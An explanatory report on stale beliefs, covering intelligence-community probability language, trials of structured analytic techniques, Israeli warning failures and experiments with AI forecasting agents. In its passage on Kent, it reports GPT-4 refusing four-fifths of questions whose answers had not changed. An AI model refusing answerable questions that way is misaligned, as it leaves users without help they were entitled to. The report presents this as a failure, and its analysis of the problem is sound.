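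Some developers may eventually build expiry dates into a model's memory. In *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), a system stores facts about a user and learns to stop recalling them after a set time. It is meant to forget within days where the user had lunch, but to remember a regular coffee shop for longer if the user mentions it again. The researchers chose these lifetimes themselves, which nobody could do in advance for a fact such as which government is in power.

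### Words for probability

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to express doubt in a way readers understand. In March 1951, a US estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent took this to mean about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates, they gave figures from 20% to 80% (Collins, *Words of estimative probability*).

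In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued for expressing probability in a few terms with fixed meanings. He began with an officer describing a photograph of an airfield. The officer states the location and runway length as facts, judges that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" that the other side will turn it into a bomber base. The sentences sound alike but rest on different evidence. An AI advisor's answers can have the same fault when they present a fact from training, a guess about the present and a search result with equal confidence in one paragraph.

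Some of Kent's colleagues resisted his effort to put numbers on uncertain judgments. Heard (2019), in a review of *War and Chance*, writes that Kent called them "poets" because they wanted to use the full resources of English to convey uncertainty. A later CIA note on Kent's essay acknowledges that the effort "did not prevail". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood estimative terms and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on others.

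US agencies now have a common scale, in a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI set the standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015. ODNI's *ICD 203* requires analysts to use one of two fixed sets of terms. One set is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
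| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst can think a coup unlikely while having little confidence in the sources. ODNI lists the "age and continued currency of information" among the factors that affect source quality. Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators that would change their level of uncertainty.

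An AI advisor could follow the same rules. In the four-year office example, it could write that the person is likely still in office (about 62%), that its confidence is low because its information is 18 months old, and that an election since then would change the estimate. This would be much more useful to the reader than a cutoff date alone, though its value depends on the quality of the estimate.

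Rules about wording do not guarantee consistent use. The National Intelligence University notes that the 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies applied them inconsistently. Readers may also understand official terms differently than intended. In tests on climate science and intelligence analysis, people understood word lists based on ordinary usage better than the official lists.

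In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of his essays, Kent also objects that refusing to estimate, or always giving the worst case, is useless to the reader. "Estimating", he wrote, "is what you do when you do not know". His confident error on Cuba does not undermine this point, but it is a reason to state doubt more clearly. A reader learns little from an advisor that nearly always declines, as GPT-4 did when it refused four-fifths of the questions whose answers had not changed.

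### Users' responses to warnings

None of these tests of language models measured whether a warning led people to check an answer. Some evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately themselves, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

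This suggests that expressing doubt about a particular answer can change people's behaviour. A notice at the bottom of every page is less promising because it appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help people decide which answers to check first. But the experiment did not involve outdated facts, and people who use an advisor every day may start to ignore even specific warnings.

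How much a warning should matter also depends on the stakes. If acting on an outdated name would cost an organisation 20 times as much as checking it, the organisation should check whenever the probability of a change exceeds 5%. For the four-year office, the probability reaches 5% about two and a half months after the cutoff. GPT-6 Astra launched more than four months after its cutoff, so an organisation using it for such decisions should look up the current office-holder every time, whether or not the model expresses doubt.

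## Trials of analyst protocols for people and models

An organisation can require its analysts, or its AI advisor, to follow a set procedure before answering, rather than rely on a warning that leaves the user to decide whether to check the answer. Intelligence agencies call these procedures structured analytic techniques. A 2004 law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, made them mandatory in US intelligence work. Agencies adopted most of them because they seemed sensible, and made little effort to test them, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) also found little systematic evaluation.

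Four of these techniques address errors that keep a stale prior in place.

| Protocol | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Treating an assumption as a fact |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Collecting only the evidence that fits a favoured explanation |
| Devil's advocacy | Agreement within a group that nobody questions |
| Indicators fixed in advance | Explaining away each new sign as it arrives |

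### The key assumptions check

Analysts first write down their main judgment, then list everything that must be true for it to hold, including points so familiar that people rarely mention them. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and what information would show that it is wrong. Finally, they identify the assumptions that would change the judgment if they were wrong, and watch those most closely.

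In 1973, these questions should have prompted Israeli analysts to check how old Marwan's information about Egypt's war plan was, although they would not have learned the new plan that way.

The check also depends on the evidence that earlier analysts kept. After the 1973 war, Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, searched the files for reports that contradicted the official conception. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, recalls Ben Porat telling him that officers had judged most such reports unreliable and so had not filed them. Anyone who had checked the conception against the files would have found little evidence against it. This account is one man's recollection. An AI advisor can also miss contrary evidence if its stored belief shapes its search queries, as in the PayPal case.

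The check takes little effort, and its questions are well suited to finding stale priors. But the evidence for it comes mainly from past failures in which nobody seems to have done it properly, and this is much weaker evidence than a trial would give.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He meant it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The version that British analysts learned for the main trial has eight steps:

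1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent they are, from -2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings, and rank the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first.
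6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would help to confirm or refute it.

The fifth step can rank a hypothesis above one with more support. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and -2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and -1. ACH ranks the second higher because its negative total is smaller, even though nearly all the evidence supports the first. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Unlike a single black swan, which refutes the claim that all swans are white, a single report can seldom refute the claim that a country is building a nuclear weapon.

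ACH also has no step for prior probabilities. The trial suggests that this omission can do harm, though it might seem helpful when the prior is stale.

The trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half received half a day of training in ACH and then had to use it, while the others could work however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). They also knew how common each of 12 traits, such as being employed, was in each tribe and whether the man had it. Treating the traits as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he belonged to the Conda tribe, the most likely of the four.

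The table combines results from two papers on the same trial, one by Mandel and colleagues and the other by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

| Measure | Used ACH | Free choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
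| Considered how informative each trait was | 80% | 32% |
| Tested the conclusion against other assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and the last figure for the second group covers only the 16 analysts whose working the researchers could compare with their conclusion. ACH helped analysts to recognise informative traits. Their ratings of the traits' usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who were better at rating the traits were hardly any more accurate.

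The population shares, which serve as the prior, largely explain why the task was so hard for people using ACH. Someone who weighed all 12 traits perfectly but ignored the shares would have wrongly favored the Acanda tribe, giving it 36% and Conda 33%. Acanda makes up only 5% of the population, so including the shares lowers its probability to 8%, the lowest of the four tribes. An AI advisor would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted every startling news report because the report fit a change of government better than continuity.

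This also limits what the trial can show about stale priors, since the population shares were correct and the analysts had no earlier belief to give up. A 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues describe, came closer to testing them. Its 24 participants first saw evidence against one hypothesis and later saw evidence for it. ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group had less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make people readier to switch hypotheses, as they would need to do to correct a stale prior.

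The version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British analysts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Together, six experiments suggest that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do some harm.

Part of the difficulty is that people do not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the hypotheses by negative evidence alone, as the fifth step requires. Most counted evidence for and against each hypothesis, which makes better use of the information. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, and strict use might produce different results. Welton Chang and colleagues warned in 2018 that structured techniques can make judgments less consistent, and the trial gave some support to this, since only one of the 25 analysts applied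 the rating scale the same way to every trait.

Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend, and that they also leave a record reviewers can compare with later events. Both would be useful even without a gain in accuracy. But nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, so a reviewer who relied on the table would have misunderstood them.

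### Statistical correction and training

Mandel and colleagues had more success by correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The researchers adjusted each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total drop of 61%.

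Much of that gain came from making extreme answers more moderate. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 13.5 points, slightly lower than the average analyst's after correction. Averaging all 50 analysts' answers produced a smaller error than that, so the analysts collectively had some information. Averaging just two or three people gave most of the benefit. Averaging would not have helped if all 50 had started with the same outdated population figures, just as it does not help when AI models all lack the same news.

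Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence that training helps people. In contests that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. People who revised their forecasts more often also tended to be more accurate. Frequent revision may not have caused the greater accuracy, because people who follow the news closely have more reasons to revise.

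The training covered base rates, which ACH leaves out. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes bringing forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together. The tribe experiment supports adding at least a prior probability to any procedure that compares hypotheses.

### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate's job is to make the best case against an accepted judgment. They look for its weakest assumptions, re-examine evidence that colleagues dismissed, build a rival explanation, and present it to decision-makers. Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* reprints a summary by the Israeli scholar Eyal Pascovich, who says the aim is to encourage doubt among both analysts and decision-makers, sometimes with a deliberately artificial argument.

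The CIA's director, William Colby, wanted something similar after US agencies also failed to foresee the 1973 war. *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that Colby's staff interviewed current and former intelligence managers and found most of them opposed to a permanent advocate. Some argued that playing a role pushes a person towards ever more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with a contrary paper except worry about it. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume they always are.

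Richard Shryock, who had led the CIA's review of the 1973 failure, wanted the advocate to help analysts rather than policymakers, by pointing out what the analysts had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. The advocate would need a different perspective more than expert knowledge.

In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which an advocate would normally work only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. According to the earlier staff study, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect.

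A numerical example illustrates the criticism of artificial dissent. Suppose an official judgment is wrong 5% of the time. If an advocate has to oppose every judgment, an objection leaves the chance of error at 5%. If the advocate is free to agree, and objects to 60% of wrong judgments but only 10% of right ones, an objection raises the chance of error to 24%. Readers can still learn from the arguments of someone who always objects, but they have to read and assess them each time.

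### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel created a permanent unit on the Agranat Commission's recommendation, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, means "the opposite is true".

The unit was right in at least one important case. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the unit had argued the opposite, citing reports that Hezbollah had missiles from Iran.

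By 2023 the unit had much less influence. Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, writes that it had lost staff and that its commander held a lower rank than before. The Cipher Brief reports that it had only a handful of people.

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit nevertheless warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon attack. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report on a letter he wrote that December. He recalled sending notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and making the same case at an intelligence conference on the 26th and at a meeting with the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer together and the Palestinian Authority,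 Hamas's rival, was recovering.

This is a striking success for a tiny unit, particularly since Southern Command's red teams largely accepted the official view that same month. But the letter dates from after the attack, and the report omits the notes and how often the unit had given similar warnings before. The letter's argument also concerns Hamas's motives, and "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which Israel expected to intercept. A commander who accepted the argument might still have left the border thinly guarded.

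Bar describes a sergeant major elsewhere in the same service who had translated the Jericho Wall attack plan and listed signs that Hamas was about to carry it out. On 28 September, a day after the unit head's last warning, her superiors agreed to discuss her findings after the holidays. Her evidence of how Hamas would attack, combined with the unit head's argument that it had reason to attack soon, would have made a much stronger case than either alone.

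The unit's record suggests that an independent challenger can be right when the main service is wrong. It also shows that a correct challenge has little effect unless someone has to respond to it. Requiring commanders to act on a challenge or record why they rejected it might have helped, although an overloaded commander could comply by writing a single sentence.

### Indicators fixed in advance

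Analysts can also decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds. They list events they would expect to see if their judgment were wrong, estimate how often each would happen even if it were right, and choose how many should trigger action. They then review the list on a schedule and record which events have occurred. Because they set the standard before the evidence arrives, they cannot quietly raise it afterwards.

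Israeli intelligence adopted a system like this after 1973. Officers were to tick off signs of war and estimate the danger from the total, whatever they believed about the enemy's intentions. Bar writes that the practice had eroded by 2023. One of the traditional signs appeared before the Hamas attack, when Hamas disabled cameras in observation towers and three observation balloons also stopped working. The division guarding the border knew but did not raise the alert, and it postponed repairs until after the holiday.

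Counting warning signs can reveal a danger that no single sign would. Suppose each of ten signs appears on 10% of ordinary nights and 60% of nights before an attack, independently of the others. Any one of them appears on about 36 ordinary nights a year, so an officer has good reason to dismiss it. Four or more appear on only 1.3% of ordinary nights but on about 95% of nights before an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 1,000, seeing four or more signs raises it to about 7%.

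Such a rule would still produce nearly five false alarms a year, and an enemy who learned the list could set off more. The signs would also not be independent, because a single military exercise can produce several at once. Analysts therefore need to choose signs with different causes and a response that is practical to repeat.

Good indicators are hard to write. In the ACH trial, 18 of the 25 trained analysts listed at least one, 68 in total. Dhami and colleagues judged that 22 could confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 could refute it, and 27 could do either depending on the circumstances. Indicators in the last group allow the reinterpretation that the protocol is supposed to prevent. The trial did not follow events after the analysis, so it could not measure whether the indicators would have helped.

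In *Early Warning Revisited*, a study published by the Israeli military, Shapira proposes that early warning should also cover changes that undermine the assumptions behind existing policy. This would connect indicators to the assumptions check. For instance, an analyst who thinks a rival wants quiet would look for signs that quiet no longer serves the rival's interests, rather than wait for troops to move.

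### Belief records and Bayesian updating in models

Some of these procedures have counterparts in software. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, describes a forecasting system that keeps a written record of its beliefs. At each step, a language model runs a search or uses another tool, then updates a form containing a probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model can take up to ten steps before it submits a forecast.

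Murphy tested the record by running the same system with and without it on 400 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. Scores are scaled so that perfect foresight gets 100 and always answering 50% gets 50.

| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | -0.4 |

The record helped both Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. Nearly all the gain came from the half of the questions that were on prediction markets or similar sites, where the prompt included the crowd's current estimate. On these, repeating the crowd's estimate scored 81.5, while the models without the record scored between 78.9 and 80.4, apparently because their searches led them away from a good initial estimate. With the record, the Gemini models scored 83 to 84 and their repeated forecasts for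 the same question varied much less, which suggests that the record corrects over-reaction to new information more than failure to update.

The test therefore offers only indirect evidence about stale priors, because the crowd's estimate gave each model an up-to-date prior, which an advisor relying on old training text lacks. Murphy also tested the form as a whole, so his results cannot show whether the section for contrary evidence, the part most like ACH, contributed anything.

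One of his examples does involve a break with precedent. The model had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, its forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% after the model found President Trump's executive order and a change in Google Maps. Just before submitting, the model lowered it to 28% because WorldAtlas used static map images, which take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. The model had abandoned a strong precedent after one good piece of evidence, then corrected itself when it considered what else had to be true for the name to appear. The other four runs missed the point about the maps, and the average of all five was 57%.

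Murphy also tried to make the updating follow Bayes' rule exactly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, $r(1)$, and if it were not, $r(0)$. The software then calculated

$$\lambda=\log\frac{r(1)+0.5}{r(0)+0.5}$$

and added $\alpha\lambda$ to the log odds, where $\alpha$ is a fraction that reduces the weight of each update because search results overlap. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the ordinary system using the same evidence and 63.1 for the starting estimate alone. When the model rated the full search results without a summary or any record of earlier evidence, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.05, which means nearly ignoring them. Murphy chose each $\alpha$ on the same questions he used for scoring, so even these results are probably flattering.

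The problem was that the ratings were poor substitutes for likelihoods, since Bayes' rule gives the right answer when the likelihoods are right. The rating scale also limits how far one search can move a model's estimate. The largest possible ratio is 10.5 to 0.5, or 21, and with the $\alpha$ of 0.35 in the best version, a search can multiply the odds by at most about 2.9. A system that gave a change of government a prior of 1 in 1,000 would need seven searches with perfect ratings to reach even odds, although a single reliable news report should be enough.

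Telling a model to reason in Bayesian terms does not seem to work either. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models. Most prompts made almost no difference to forecasting accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but encouraging Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts markedly worse.

Murphy tried using a final model to check for mistakes. It read the reasoning from every run and could search to settle disagreements. In preliminary tests, it did worse than a simple average of the forecasts, though he gives no figures. Debate between models also cannot supply recent news that both of them lack.

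A model told to play devil's advocate will argue against a true answer as readily as against a false one, as will a human advocate who must always object. If an advisor has just read an accurate report of a surprising event, these arguments could make its judgment worse by giving it reasons to disbelieve the report. Devil's advocacy is more useful if it leads the advisor to look for new evidence.

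### An illustration: who governs this country today?

The procedure below is an untested illustration that combines an assumptions check with indicators fixed in advance. In this example, an advisor's training text ends in April, and a user asks in early December who governs a certain country. The advisor's stored answer is the president who was in office in April.

The advisor first writes down that answer with its date. It then lists what must be true for the answer to hold today and uses each assumption to decide what to search for.

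| Assumption | What the advisor must search for | Result that overturns the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same person holds the office | The title of the office and the current month, without a name | Two reports naming someone else, from outlets that did their own reporting |
| No scheduled change has taken place | Elections and the end of terms since April | An official record that someone else has taken office |
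| The office still holds power | Coups, invasions and new constitutions since April | Reports that another body, such as a military council, is running the country |
| The search results are recent | Something the president did in the past week | None, but if no page is newer than April, the advisor can state only who governed in April |

The first search leaves out the president's name to avoid the problem in the PayPal case. The fourth search prevents the mistake of treating a lack of news about a change as support for the old answer when the search could not have found such news. A report that the president signed a law yesterday is much better evidence than a lack of reports about a coup.

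The advisor also needs a fixed list of reasons for rejecting a report. Acceptable reasons could include a later correction, an outlet that does not exist, or a second story that copies the first. The list would exclude the reasons found in Gemini 3's reasoning, such as a date after its training or a resemblance to satire. Since an attacker could create two fake news sites, the organisation should choose in advance which outlets count.

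A rough calculation shows why the threshold is two reports. If a leader has a 1% chance of leaving office each month, the chance of a change in seven months is about 7%. Suppose a report naming someone else is 50 times as likely if the office has changed hands as if it has not. One such report raises the probability of a change to 78%, and a second, independent report raises it to over 99%. If the second report copies the first, the probability stays at about 78%.

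Ordinary software should run the searches and count the reports, and the model should read the pages and extract names and dates. Trained analysts skipped steps of ACH even when researchers told them to follow it, and in the tests on Vietnam's reform, five of six models never used a tool that would have given them the date. Software can also stop the advisor from answering until every search has finished.

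The searches may find only one report, especially in the first hour after an event. The advisor should then name the outlet, say that it reports a new leader, and add that no second source has confirmed it yet. If reports conflict about who is in control, the advisor should name the rival claimants and the institutions or territory each holds.
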